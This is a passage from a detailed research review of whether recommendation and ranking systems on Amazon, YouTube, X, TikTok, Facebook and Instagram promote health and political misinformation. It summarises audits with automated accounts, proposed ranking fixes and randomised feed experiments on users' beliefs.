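| Effect of past behaviour on search results | None detected | None in three sort orders, unclear in the default order |

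The two audits agree about the filter bubble on the homepage but differ on the effect of adding products to the cart. Hussein and Eldardiry found average misinformation scores of 0.163 after browsing and 0.185 after adding to the cart, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But the researchers pooled accounts that had browsed or added to the cart misleading, neutral and debunking products, so they could have missed an effect that occurs only with misleading ones.

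The wording of a query affected search results much more than the account's history did. Hussein and Eldardiry found an average score of 0.26 for queries that leaned towards misinformation, 0.13 for neutral queries and −0.63 for queries that leaned against it. Juneja and Mitra could not test whether search results in the default order were personalised, because even identical accounts received quite different results.

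Hussein and Eldardiry did not believe that Amazon recommended misleading vaccine products deliberately. Their audit could not test this. However, misleading products had more ratings, and higher ones, than products that opposed misinformation, so a system that favours popular products and matches them to customers' past interests would promote them without anyone at Amazon choosing to.

### How many shoppers were affected?

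The audits used automated visitors, so they cannot show how many real people saw or bought these products. The automated visitors' browsing was also unlike that of most customers, since few shoppers look only at anti-vaccine books for a week.

Indirect evidence suggests real demand for misleading products. Lists such as "Customers who bought this item also bought" reflect other people's orders. The seven misleading books in Juneja and Mitra's second experiment had a median of 717 customer ratings, compared with 175 for the seven debunking books, although the researchers had picked both sets from the most-rated books of their kind. The misleading books therefore had many buyers, but the ratings don't measure how many of those buyers found them through Amazon's rankings. That would take an experiment like the one that hid Amazon's own brands from randomly chosen shoppers.

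### What Amazon has changed

Amazon changed how it treated anti-vaccine books in March 2021, after Biden White House officials complained about its search results. The main public source is *The Censorship-Industrial Complex* (2024), a report by the Republican majority staff of the House Judiciary Committee. The report argues that the government coerced Amazon into censorship. Whether or not that is right, the internal emails it quotes are useful evidence of what the company did.

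According to those emails, Amazon created a "Do Not Promote" class for anti-vaccine books and assigned 43 products to it on 9 March. It also decided to expand the set of search terms that trigger a label directing shoppers to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. An Amazon vice president told the committee that the company had already been considering the new class for about a month.

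Staff had first decided against changing the results by hand, according to another email quoted in Fox Business' *Email trove shows Amazon 'censored' vaccine books after pestering from White House*. Their reasons were that the change would be too visible and that it "won't fix the problem long-term … because of customer behavior associates". This seems to mean that the software would relearn the same associations from shoppers, which fits Hussein and Eldardiry's view that the recommendations were not deliberate.

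The emails do not show how much the new class reduced exposure or whether it still applies. In a September 2021 letter to Amazon, Adam Schiff (2021), then a Democratic member of Congress, complained that the company's content guidelines still did not mention vaccine misinformation. He also cited Juneja and Mitra's figure of over 10%, but they collected their data before the change, so the figure cannot show whether the change worked.

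Amazon has more clearly tightened its rules for supplements. Its *Dietary supplements* policy bans disease claims that the FDA has not authorised. In 2024, the company began to require checks by outside laboratories, giving priority to supplements for weight management, sexual enhancement and sports, according to NutraIngredients' *The rule of 3* (2024). All supplements need outside verification from 2026, and sellers typically have 90 days to provide it, according to *Amazon Supplements Update 2026* by the testing company Certified Laboratories. NSF, one of the approved verifiers, lists a review of the label for unauthorised or misleading health claims among the checks for higher-risk supplements.

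These checks could remove some false claims before the software ranks the product. Their effect depends on enforcement, since in 2020 Juneja and Mitra found many supplements that broke Amazon's existing policy on disease claims. The checks also do not apply to books, which made up most of the misleading products in the study's search results.

### Cancer cures and machine-written books

Misleading cancer books were still prominent in Amazon's search results in August 2023. For *Selling Misleading “Cancer Cure” Books on Amazon*, Zenone, van Schalkwyk and colleagues (2024) searched the site for "cancer cure" without logging in and examined the first 1,000 English-language books. They judged 49.4% misleading because the title or description promoted scientifically unsupported treatments. On the first page of results, the share was 69.7%.

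One description claimed that a patient had cured advanced colon cancer with carrot juice, and another promised a cure for bone cancer within a month or even a week. About a third of the misleading books disparaged conventional treatments such as chemotherapy, which could lead readers to delay or refuse effective care.

The 49.4% does not mean that the problem has grown since the vaccine audits, because "cancer cure" is a loaded query that tends to return books with big promises, and the researchers used different criteria. They did not measure sales or what happened to readers.

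Software that writes text has since made such books much cheaper to produce. Two business school professors gathered data on 10 million Amazon books and found that the number of new e-books rose from around 100,000 a month in 2022 to more than 300,000 at the end of 2025, with non-fiction the most affected by AI (*New York Times* reporting, summarised by FlowingData, 2026). Amazon disputed the growth but did not release its own figures.

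Health books are part of this trend. Originality.ai, a company that sells software for detecting machine-written text, published *82% of Amazon “Herbal Remedies” Books in 2025 Were Likely AI-Written*. The figure is the share of books published from January to September that were likely at least partly machine-written, according to The Week's *Beware! that herbal remedy book in Amazon wishlist* (2025). The company has a commercial interest in the result, and its software doesn't test whether a book's advice is correct. Errors in some subjects could be fatal. The president of the New York Mycological Society told 404 Media that a poor description in a foraging guide could lead someone to eat a poisonous mushroom.

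We found no audits from 2025 or 2026 that measured how Amazon or another shop ranks misleading health products, including supplements and machine-written books. The closest recent study, *How You Ask Shapes What You Get* (2026), used 30 accounts to search TikTok and found possible misinformation in 21.8% of 7,199 results about cancer. This result doesn't show how shops rank health products, because a video site has different content and ranks it for different reasons.

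### A higher standard for health searches

Juneja and Mitra argue that Amazon should not rank health products with the same methods it uses for chocolate. They propose that its search and recommendation software account for misinformation, and that health products meet a minimum standard before Amazon sells or advertises them. Human raters could check the results for important queries, as they do at Google, which expects medical pages to come from reputable sources.

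Suppose a shop ranks books by expected earnings per view and earns $5 per sale on each of two books about vaccines. If six in 100 viewers buy the misleading book and four in 100 buy the accurate one, the shop expects to earn $0.30 and $0.20 per view, so the misleading book ranks first. If the shop multiplies the scores of misleading books by 0.5 in health searches, that book's score falls to 0.15 and the accurate book moves ahead. Any multiplier below two-thirds would have the same effect. The shop's expected earnings would fall by $0.10 for each view of the top place, which may be why Juneja and Mitra doubt that Amazon will act without public pressure.

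Juneja and Mitra also suggest measures that don't change the order of search results, such as a meter showing how much misinformation the results contain, or a notice that an author is known for opposing vaccines. At the other extreme, Amazon could ban anti-vaccine products or block the results of anti-vaccine searches. They did not test any of these ideas on shoppers.

Deciding which products are misleading is the hardest part. One researcher labeled 3,367 of the products in the audits, and three paid workers judged each of the other 1,630. Amazon could not check every new book this way, so Juneja and Mitra recommend starting with the health topics people search for most.

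A bookseller also has reasons to stock views that most doctors reject. In 2019, Amazon defended its approach by telling Schiff that it gave customers "access to a variety of viewpoints". Ranking a book lower restricts that access less than banning it, because people who want the book can still search for its title. The case for stricter ranking is strongest for neutral queries such as "vaccine", where the shopper has not asked for either side. Amazon had accurate books to show these shoppers, since the newest arrivals leaned towards debunking misinformation for seven of the ten vaccine topics.

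## Do video and social media recommenders lead people to false content?

An automated account's Amazon homepage filled with vaccine misinformation once the account began clicking on misleading books. Researchers have found similar filter bubbles on YouTube, but only for some false claims. There is much less evidence for the greater fear, that video recommenders gradually lead people to misinformation they had no interest in.

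The studies are easy to misread because they measure different things. Some researchers check whether a video makes a false claim, others count everything from an untrustworthy source, and many measure only how far a video leans left or right. A partisan video can be accurate, so a finding about partisan videos is weak evidence about false ones.

### The early YouTube audits

Several audits published around 2020 suggested that YouTube's recommendations led viewers to unreliable or extreme videos. Spinelli and Crovella found that chains of recommendations moved away from reliable sources and towards unscientific views, while Ribeiro and colleagues traced recommendation paths from large media channels to extreme ones. YouTube had changed its algorithm substantially in 2019 and promised further improvements.

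Tomlein, Pecher and colleagues (2021), in *An Audit of Misinformation Filter Bubbles on YouTube*, checked whether the promises had made a difference. They also asked whether a viewer who is already in a misinformation filter bubble can get out of it. They looked for false claims directly, on five subjects: the 9/11 attacks, the moon landing, vaccines, the flat earth and "chemtrails" (the belief that aircraft deliberately spray dangerous chemicals). In March 2021, ten automated accounts worked through each subject as follows:

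1. The account logged in and ran five searches, such as "9/11 conspiracy", to record what YouTube showed at the start.
2. It watched 40 popular videos that promoted the false claim, for up to 30 minutes each.
3. It watched 40 videos that debunked the claim.
4. It deleted its viewing history so that the team could use it again.

The accounts saved the recommendations beside every video and repeated the searches after every second one. The researchers then watched and labelled 2,914 videos, of which 244 promoted misinformation and 628 debunked or mocked it. As in the Amazon audits, videos promoting misinformation scored +1, those debunking it −1 and all others 0.

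| Average score of the top ten recommendations | Start | After promoting videos | After debunking videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9/11 | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.07 |
| Chemtrails | 0.00 | 0.05 | −0.15 |
| Flat earth | −0.17 | −0.06 | −0.47 |
| Moon landing | −0.20 | −0.40 | −0.42 |
| All five subjects | −0.07 | 0.01 | −0.27 |

The bottom row comes from a shorter account of the study by Tomlein, Pecher and colleagues, *Black-box Audit of YouTube's Video Recommendation*.

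A clear bubble formed for 9/11. The share of recommendations that promoted the conspiracy theory rose from 14% to 43% after the promoting videos, then fell to 13% after the debunking videos. Vaccine recommendations, which started at a score of −0.10, also got significantly worse after the promoting videos. The changes for chemtrails and the flat earth were small enough to be due to chance, and recommendations for the moon landing improved.

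Watching debunking videos significantly improved the recommendations for every subject except the moon landing, where they were already good. For flat-earth accounts, the share of recommendations that were debunking videos rose from 19% at the start to 48%. A viewer could therefore escape the bubble, but few real believers would watch 40 videos that argue against their views.

Watching videos that promoted misinformation did not, however, make search results worse for any subject, and the results for the flat earth improved. This matches the Amazon audits, in which an account's history affected the homepage much more clearly than it affected search.

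Tomlein and colleagues also compared their results with Hussein, Juneja and Mitra's mid-2019 audit of the same five subjects. Overall, YouTube recommended about as much misinformation as before. Recommendations about the moon landing improved, but for vaccines the share of videos debunking misinformation fell from 29% to 9%, and the share promoting it rose from 1% to 8%. The researchers suspect that new videos about COVID-19 caused much of this change. An audit of recommendations can't easily show whether the algorithm got worse or the available videos did.

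Because the team labelled recommendations by hand, they covered only those for the first two videos and the last two of each stage, and left out the homepage. In a longer version of the study, *Auditing YouTube's Recommendation Algorithm for Misinformation Filter Bubbles* (2022), the researchers trained a model to label the remaining videos, with an accuracy of 0.82. These labels showed that misinformation dropped suddenly when an account began to watch debunking videos. Recommendations beside a video seem to depend heavily on what the viewer is watching at that moment.

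### An audit with 100,000 accounts

Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues ran a much larger test of political videos in *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (2023). They trained about 100,000 sock puppet accounts, each on 100 videos from one of five groups (very left, left, centre, right and very right). They then recorded each account's homepage and had it follow the "up next" recommendation 20 times in a row, as YouTube's autoplay would.

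To place each video politically, the researchers looked at who had shared it on Twitter:

slant = (R − L) / (R + L)

L and R count the well-known left-wing and right-wing figures that those people followed. If they followed 5 on the left and 15 on the right, the video's slant would be (15 − 5)/(15 + 5) = 0.5. The scale runs from −1 to +1, with scores below −0.6 counted as very left and scores above 0.6 as very right. The slant describes a video's audience, not the video's accuracy.

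| | Very left accounts | Very right accounts |
|---|---|---|
| First homepage video from the same extreme | 58.0% | 65.5% |
| First homepage video from the same side | 77% | 81.7% |
| First homepage video from the opposing side | 16.2% | 8.3% |
| Change in same-extreme videos along the trail | No clear rise | +37% |
| Average slant of same-extreme videos, start to end of trail | −0.75 to −0.79 | 0.77 to 0.79 |

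YouTube mostly recommended videos that agreed with what the accounts had watched, and did so more strongly on the right. It did not lead the accounts to noticeably more extreme videos, as the change was only 0.02 or 0.04 on a two-point scale. Haroon and colleagues also trained about thirty accounts on equal amounts of very left and very right video, and the homepage recommendations for those accounts leaned heavily to the right.

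The study comes closest to misinformation in its results on "problematic" channels. The researchers used existing lists of 4,150 such channels and found that these channels' share of up-next recommendations rose from 1.2% at the first step to 2.5% at the tenth. About 36% of accounts came across at least one, ranging from 32% of left and centre accounts to 40% of very right ones.

These two figures are compatible because each account received about 80 recommendations in all. Together, the accounts saw about 90,000 recommendations of problematic channels, or 0.9 each on average. Since nearly two-thirds saw none, the rest saw about 2.5 each. Problematic channels made up 1.4% of all recommendations to very right accounts and 1.1% of those to very left accounts.

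The lists include conspiracy and QAnon channels, but also channels labelled "Socialist", "ReligiousConservative" and "IDW" (the "intellectual dark web", a loose group of commentators), so recommended content from a listed channel is not necessarily false. The count may also miss some channels, because the lists covered fewer of those that accounts reached later in the trail.

### How the design of an audit changes its result

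Haroon and colleagues reported a tilt to the right at about the same time as Ibrahim and colleagues concluded that YouTube's algorithm leaned left in the United States. To explain how such contradictions arise, Chandio, Dar and Nithyanand (2024) compared the two studies in *How Audit Methods Impact Our Understanding of YouTube's Recommendation Systems*. They found that the studies differed in how the accounts kept their history, how much of each video the accounts watched and which video they started from.

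Chandio and colleagues tested which choices matter by changing one at a time and running both versions simultaneously. For example, they trained accounts on 32 videos that were either obscure and fringe or popular and mainstream, then started each trail from either an obscure video or a popular one.

| Change in the audit | Effect on the recommendations |
|---|---|
| Different training videos | Popularity changed by 0.8 to 1.8 million views |
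| Different starting video | Popularity changed by 1.5 to 2.9 million views |
| Tenth step instead of the first | Average popularity fell from 13.7 to 6.0 million views |
| Watching less of each video | No detectable difference |
| Browser cookies instead of a logged-in account | No detectable difference |

A single starting video affected the results more than the 32 videos before it. Chandio and colleagues call this a recency bias, and it fits the sudden drop in misinformation that Tomlein's team saw when the accounts switched to debunking videos. The starting video is also a likely reason the studies disagree about YouTube's political leaning, since two of the other differences between them had no detectable effect in these tests. But the researchers ran only a few trails for each setting, so they could have missed small effects.

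Videos ten steps into a trail of YouTube recommendations were less popular and more similar to each other than those at the start. An audit that follows a long trail will therefore find more obscure material than one that records only the first page, even if both are accurate. Neither audit shows how far real viewers go down such a "rabbit hole".

Chandio and colleagues found that deleting an account's history changed the popularity and subjects of the videos YouTube recommended, so deletion seems to remove much of what YouTube has learned. This supports the design of the Tomlein audit, which reused accounts after deleting their history. Chandio and colleagues did not measure misinformation or political slant, so their tests show how an audit's result can change but not which earlier audit was right.

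### What would real viewers have watched anyway?

People ignore most of what a platform suggests, unlike automated accounts that always click on the next recommendation. In a simulation by Ribeiro and colleagues that Chandio's team cites, a user who always followed "up next" saw more and more niche content. When the simulated user instead chose videos by taste, the recommender made niche content less prominent.

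In studies of real browsing records, people's viewing of radical videos on YouTube does not increase on average, either over time or during long sessions, and it closely tracks what they read on other sites. This suggests that people's preferences matter more than the algorithm. But the records show only what people watched, so the recommender could still have offered more extreme videos that they ignored.

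Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, combined the two methods. They took the viewing histories of real people from a panel of 87,988 Americans who had let researchers record their desktop browsing between October 2021 and December 2022. For each of 125 people, they ran four automated accounts:

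1. All four accounts watched the same 60 videos that the person had watched, so YouTube had the same information about each of them.
2. One account then watched the person's next 60 videos.
3. The other three followed the recommendations instead. One always took the top video beside the current one, one picked at random from that list, and one picked at random from the homepage.

The researchers could then calculate

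preference = partisanship of the person's own videos − partisanship of the recommended videos

For example, if the person's next videos averaged 0.20 and the recommended ones averaged 0.12, the person's choices would account for the difference of 0.08. A negative difference would mean the recommended videos were more partisan than the ones the person watched.

All three ways of following recommendations led, on average, to less partisan viewing than people chose for themselves. The estimated baseline difference was 0.047 for the homepage, 0.029 for the top recommendation and 0.016 for a random one from the list beside the video. Each far-right video in the first 60 widened the difference by 0.002 to 0.003. For people who mostly watched centrist news, the recommendations differed little from their own choices.

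In another experiment, accounts with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. Far-right recommendations almost disappeared from the list beside the video within about 30 videos of the switch, even for accounts that had watched 120 videos before it. They lasted longer on the homepage, especially for accounts with a long history. This again suggests that the list beside a video depends mainly on recent viewing.

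Exposure was also highly concentrated. Among 24,871 viewing histories from people who watched at least 140 videos, about 66% consisted almost entirely of centrist news, and only 1.12% were mostly far-right. The 100,000-account audit used equal numbers of accounts trained to be very right and centrist, so its overall averages do not describe a typical audience. Even a small share of YouTube's audience can be many people, since the platform has more than 250 million active users in the United States.

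Such audits also tend to miss the role of subscriptions. Haroon and colleagues cite a study by Chen and colleagues, who found that subscriptions and links from other sites help bring people with high levels of racial resentment to extremist channels. Once these people watch extremist videos, YouTube recommends more. Their preferences and YouTube's recommendations can therefore reinforce each other, even if the recommender rarely introduces people to the channels.

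The counterfactual method can't fully separate users' preferences from the recommender's influence, because past recommendations had already influenced the viewing histories. Someone who subscribed to a channel after YouTube recommended it would later appear to prefer it. The experiment also used people with centrist and far-right histories, measured partisanship at the level of whole channels, and covered the period after YouTube's 2019 changes. It gives good evidence that YouTube was not making heavy partisan viewers more extreme in 2021 and 2022, but it did not count false claims.

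### Why might unreliable sources gain from X's ranking?

Much of the content on X is short posts that users can repost with one click. Li and Gao used their simulation of the 2023 system to test whether the ranking formula itself helps posts that link to untrustworthy sources. They divided users' actions into quick reactions (likes and reposts) and slower responses (replies and quotes, which require writing something). The ranking score adds all of these together, so enough likes and reposts can make up for a lack of replies, which Li and Gao call "engagement fungibility".

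To test the idea, they multiplied the usual score by a "gate", a number between 0 and 1 that falls when the system expects few slow responses:

gate = 1 / (1 + e^(−(slow − θ)/c))

"Slow" is the part of the score that comes from predicted replies and quotes, θ is the value of "slow" at which the gate equals one half, and c sets how sharply the gate opens. The following invented example uses X's 2023 weights, with θ = 1 and c = 0.5, and leaves out quotes.

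| | Post A | Post B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like (weight 0.5) | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Chance of a repost (weight 1) | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Chance of a reply (weight 13.5) | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Quick part of the score | 1.35 | 0.20 |
| Slow part of the score | 0.27 | 1.35 |
| Usual score | 1.62 | 1.55 |
| Gate | 0.19 | 0.67 |
| Score with the gate | 0.31 | 1.04 |

Post A scores higher under the usual formula because of its likes and reposts, even though few people are expected to reply. With the gate, post B scores much higher than post A.

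The gate affects unreliable sources only if their posts attract a different mix of reactions from other posts, as they do in Li and Gao's data. Among posts with the same total engagement, replies made up 33.0% of the replies, reposts and quotes on posts linking to low-credibility sites, compared with 46.4% on posts linking to mainstream news sites. In the simulation, the gate reduced the low-credibility posts' share of exposure by about 5% of its previous level with θ = 1 and about 8% with θ = 2.

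Changing the weights worked much less well. Of the 2,083 combinations Li and Gao tried, 74% ranked low-credibility posts even higher relative to mainstream ones. Completely ignoring likes and reposts achieved only 7% of the gate's effect. The weights that X published in August 2026 made no measurable difference. But in the model by Germano and colleagues, a lower weight on sharing clearly reduced misinformation. One possible reason is that their model let each round of reactions change the next ranking, while Li and Gao calculated only the immediate effect.

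X's ranking gives low-credibility posts more exposure than they would get with the gate, but on average still less than mainstream posts get. Among the 18,884 posts with links that Li and Gao could classify, the average post from a low-credibility source received only about a third as many impressions as one from a mainstream source. The study therefore does not support the conclusion that X shows people more unreliable news than reliable news.

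The study also concerns sources rather than claims, and its own checks show that the difference matters. Li and Gao had a language model rate 400 posts without telling it how credible their sources were. The gate lowered the misleading posts slightly less than the others. They also found that 851 posts with Community Notes, which are fact-checking notes written by X users, relied less on quick reactions than similar posts without notes. The proposed mechanism may therefore explain some of the exposure that unreliable websites get, but it does not explain why false claims spread.

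The simulation has other limits. The researchers could label the sources of only 2.2% of the 40 million posts, and all the posts concerned the 2024 US election. The simulated ranking model also learned from far less data than X's. Still, it gave low-credibility posts 22.1% of the exposure among the labelled posts, close to the 20.6% of impressions they actually received.

### Can the code settle the question?

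The code that X released in 2025, which Bekavac and Mayer audited, can't show how much false content the feed contains. It includes labels such as "UntrustedUrl" and "DoNotAmplify", which X might use to limit unreliable content, but the release doesn't show what triggers them.

X now leaves much of the judgement about posts to Grok, its language model. When the relevant setting is on, Grok attaches 13 labels or scores to each post, and four filters can remove posts it marks as gore, adult content, spam or violence, but none of the four is for false claims. Grok also labels whether a post is "slop" or low quality, but the code defines neither term, so an auditor can't tell whether these labels reduce misinformation or penalise legitimate posts.

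In 2023, X multiplied the scores of posts from users who paid for a blue checkmark. The multiplier was four for their followers and two for everyone else, so an unreliable account could buy extra reach. Bekavac and Mayer found that the 2025 version no longer uses these multipliers, but its ranking model still receives the author's verification status. It is unclear from the code whether this raises or lowers a post's score.

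An observational study by Corsi, which Li and Gao cite, did find that low-credibility content was amplified on Twitter, but it too measured the credibility of sources rather than of individual claims.

### Recent tests of TikTok

TikTok relies more on its For You feed than on accounts people follow, so its recommender may have more influence than those on other platforms. In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) tested the recommender with 68 automated accounts in the United States in September 2025 and January 2026. Their topics were the flat earth, vaccines, climate change and US politics, with cooking as a neutral comparison.

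Each account first used search to find 25 videos on its topic, and watched, liked and bookmarked them. It then spent up to an hour a day on the For You feed, usually for 15 days, watching and liking videos that matched its topic and opinion and skipping most others after a second or two. A language model classified the videos to find matches. In tests, it identified the topic correctly at least 95% of the time and the opinion at least 90%.

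Some accounts started with both cooking videos and a polarising topic. Cooking soon took over their feeds almost completely, even after the researchers gave the accounts another 25 videos on the polarising topic. Other accounts started with only the polarising topic, but also watched any cooking videos that TikTok happened to show them:

| Topic | Videos on the topic shown to eight accounts in 15 days |
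|---|---|
| Climate change | 6 |
| Vaccines | 126 |
| Flat earth | 735 |
| US politics | 5,117 |

On TikTok, accounts that started with anti-vaccine videos saw an average of only about two videos on vaccines, whether for or against, so the platform did not build a lasting bubble of vaccine misinformation even when an account's viewing history suggested interest in it. Flat-earth believers got a growing number of videos that supported their view, but after five days they got more videos about cooking than about the flat earth.

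Pecher and colleagues conclude that TikTok treats topics associated with misinformation differently from ordinary politics. Popularity alone does not explain the results well, because the leading hashtags for vaccines and US politics had similar numbers of uses. But all of the accounts also showed strong interest in cooking videos, so TikTok could easily recommend those instead. An anti-vaccine viewer with no interest in cooking might have seen more anti-vaccine videos. The accounts were also new, and TikTok may treat established users differently.

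The audit measured different things for different topics. A video supporting the flat earth makes a false claim, and the anti-vaccine category covers claims that vaccines are harmful or don't work. The category for opposing climate action is broader, because it includes criticism of climate policy as well as denial of climate change. For US politics, the researchers measured only whether a video leaned left or right.

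In that part of the test, TikTok mostly gave partisan accounts more videos from their own side. Four accounts that watched both sides equally received mainly videos opposing right-wing politics, possibly because of events at the time. Audits during the 2024 election had found that TikTok's recommendations leaned right. These differences may reflect the news in different months as much as a fixed preference in the algorithm, and none of the findings shows how much false content TikTok recommended.

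*How You Ask Shapes What You Get* attempted to measure false claims about breast cancer in TikTok's search results. A language model labelled screenshots of the videos, and the researchers checked its labels against human ones. Results from search may not apply to the feed, because a person who searches for a cancer treatment has asked for videos about it, while the feed can switch to unrelated topics.

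### Can reading elsewhere change YouTube's recommendations?

Google can also learn about people from other websites that use its services. In *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube*, Chouaki, Nazir and Siby (2026) tested whether this affects YouTube's recommendations. Their automated accounts read up to 20 articles a day for five days, then returned to YouTube's homepage. Some accounts used Chrome with its default settings, which allow tracking, and others used Brave, a browser that blocks it.

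In preliminary results from 100 accounts, Chouaki and colleagues found that recommendations in a browser that allowed tracking became slightly more similar to false claims collected from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. The average similarity rose by 0.0134 on a scale with a maximum of 1. They saw no such rise in a browser that blocked tracking.

This measure compares a video's wording and subject with those of a false claim, but does not account for whether the video agrees with the claim. A video debunking a vaccine myth could score as highly as one promoting it. The result suggests that reading about certain subjects elsewhere makes YouTube recommend them a little more, but it does not suggest that YouTube recommends more misinformation.

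Larger tests of this kind have become harder to run. Audits of YouTube became common mainly because its official data service gave researchers convenient access to recommendations, and *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) notes that YouTube no longer offers that access. The most detailed counts of false claims in YouTube's recommendations therefore date from 2021, and they can't show how the current system treats the same conspiracy theories.

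## Does changing the feed change what people believe?

Audits show what a feed contains, but not whether users believe it. To test this, researchers have changed the feeds of randomly chosen users and then surveyed them. In experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election, large changes to the feed had almost no measurable effect on political attitudes. In a 2023 experiment on X, turning on the ranking algorithm shifted users' political opinions, but turning it off did not reverse the shift.

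### A chronological feed on Facebook and Instagram

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, began working with 17 outside academics in 2020. According to the NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), Meta could reject a proposed study only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, and the lead academics had the final say over what they wrote.

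*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports one of the experiments, in which a random group of volunteers got a chronological feed from late September to late December 2020 while the others kept the usual ranking. According to Tech Policy Press' *A primer on the Meta 2020 US election research studies*, the researchers had predicted that the chronological feed would reduce polarisation and leave people knowing less about the campaign.

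Participants with the ranked feed spent 73% more time on the platforms each day than the average American user. For those with the chronological feed, the figure was only 37%, which means they spent about a fifth less time there than the first group. They also saw different things:

| Change with a chronological feed | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Political content | +15.2% | +4.8% |
| Content from untrustworthy sources | +68.8% | +22.1% |
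| Uncivil posts | −43% | No decrease |

Untrustworthy sources supplied about 2.6% of what participants saw on Facebook, so a 68.8% increase would bring their share to about 4.4%. In this experiment, Facebook's ranking showed people less untrustworthy content than a chronological feed did. One likely reason is that a chronological feed favors people who post constantly, a point an expert raises in Tech Policy Press' *What can we learn from the first studies*. Another is that Meta took emergency measures against misinformation during the experiment, so the ranked feed probably contained less of it than usual.

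Despite these changes, the chronological feed did not significantly affect how far apart people were on political issues, how they felt about the other party, what they knew about politics, or their other main political attitudes.

### Feeds without reshared posts

In *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023), the same team removed every reshared post from some Facebook users' feeds for three months. The experiment bears on the worry that rewarding shares spreads falsehoods. Content from untrustworthy sources fell by 30.6%, which would take it from 2.6% of the feed to about 1.8%, but political news of all kinds fell by more than half.

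Removing reshares had no significant effect on polarisation or other political attitudes, but participants knew less about the news. Andrew Guess, one of the lead researchers, explained that reshares contain some potentially misleading content but even more content from trustworthy sources, so people lost both. The researchers were less certain how the loss of knowledge would apply to Facebook users in general.

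The fall in knowledge also helps interpret the other results, because it shows that three months of a different feed was long enough to change what people knew and that the surveys were sensitive enough to detect the change.

A third experiment, reported in *Like-Minded Sources on Facebook Are Prevalent but Not Polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), measured belief in false claims directly. It cut what 23,377 users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third. Their feeds then contained less uncivil language and more content from the other political side, but their belief in false claims did not change, nor did the seven other attitudes measured.

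### Removing repeat sources of misinformation

The 2023 experiments changed exposure to untrustworthy sources only as a side effect. Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026), in *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, changed it directly by removing those sources from people's feeds. They first measured how much content all active American adults on the two platforms saw from pages, groups, websites and public Instagram accounts that repeatedly published misinformation.

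For most people it was very little. In an article about the study, Marian-Andrei Rizoiu of UTS, the University of Technology Sydney, gives the main figures:

- Untrustworthy sources supplied 1.1% of what the median Facebook user saw and 0.1% on Instagram.
- About 23% of Facebook accounts, or 53 million, received nearly 80% of the content from these sources.
- For the most exposed 2.5% of users, these sources supplied about 60% of the political and social content they saw from pages and groups.

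The second figure implies that an account in the exposed 23% received about 13 times as much of this content as an account outside that group. The most exposed 2.5% would be nearly six million Facebook accounts. The median of 1.1% is compatible with the 2.6% in the earlier experiments because the 2.6% was an average, and a few very heavy consumers raise an average much more than a median.

For three months around the election, the researchers then removed posts by these sources from the feeds of half of nearly 16,000 consenting users, which cut exposure in those feeds by about 70%. For each platform, the surveys measured ten outcomes, including polarisation, trust in the media, whether people believed false claims and how well they could tell them from true ones. None of the ten changed measurably, even among people who had seen a lot of this content before.

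Magdalena Wojcieszak, one of the researchers, offers an explanation in the University of Warsaw's *Content exposure on social media*. She says most people have little interest in politics and see little political content, while those who do come across untrustworthy sources already hold firm views and may seek out material that supports them. If so, removing the posts takes away material those people already agreed with.

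An editorial in the Tribune Chronicle (2026), an American newspaper, said that the removal had changed beliefs "by approximately zero" and that people can make up their own minds. Rizoiu calls the study good science but warns that platforms may use it to argue that moderation achieves nothing.

### Turning X's algorithm on and off

The Meta experiments all took something away from people who had been using the ranked feed for years. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) also tested what happens when people start using a ranked feed. They didn't need X's help because the platform let users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed.

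The survey company YouGov recruited American X users in July 2023. Before the experiment, 76% of them used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. In all, 4,965 people completed the final survey. About half of each starting group had to switch, so the researchers could measure the effects of turning the algorithm on and of turning it off separately:

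| | Started chronological, stayed | Started chronological, switched | Started algorithmic, stayed | Started algorithmic, switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call investigations into Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Follow a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

People who switched to the algorithmic feed also gave higher priority to issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, their views were 0.12 standard deviations more conservative (margin of error 0.04 to 0.21) than those of people who kept the chronological feed. A shift of that size would move someone from the 50th percentile of opinion to about the 55th. The effect seemed to come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly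 changed, but the sample was too small to be sure of this difference.

Turning the algorithm off had almost no effect. The estimate on the same index was 0.02, and the published figures imply a range from about −0.03 to 0.06, narrow enough to make a full return to the earlier views unlikely. A small sample can't explain the result, since this half of the experiment had about three times as many participants as the other.

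### Why did the opinions not change back?

Gauthier and colleagues think the answer lies in whom people follow. Using a browser extension, they collected the first 100 posts that participants would see in each feed:

| Share of posts | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative content | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal content | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
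| From news outlets | 26.7% | 11.3% |

Both feeds contained more liberal than conservative content, but the algorithm increased conservative content by more. It also more than halved the share of posts from news outlets. The proposed explanation then has three steps:

1. The algorithm shows people posts from accounts they don't follow, including conservative activists.
2. Some people like what they see and follow those accounts.
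3. A chronological feed shows posts from every followed account, so the activists' posts keep coming after the algorithm is off.

The researchers checked whether the accounts people had newly followed were enough to change a chronological feed. They compared people who started on a chronological feed and switched to the algorithm with people who stayed. Afterwards, a chronological feed would have shown the first group 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the second. This supports the explanation, but the comparison relies on a few hundred people who ran the extension, and it does not prove that the new accounts caused the change in opinions.

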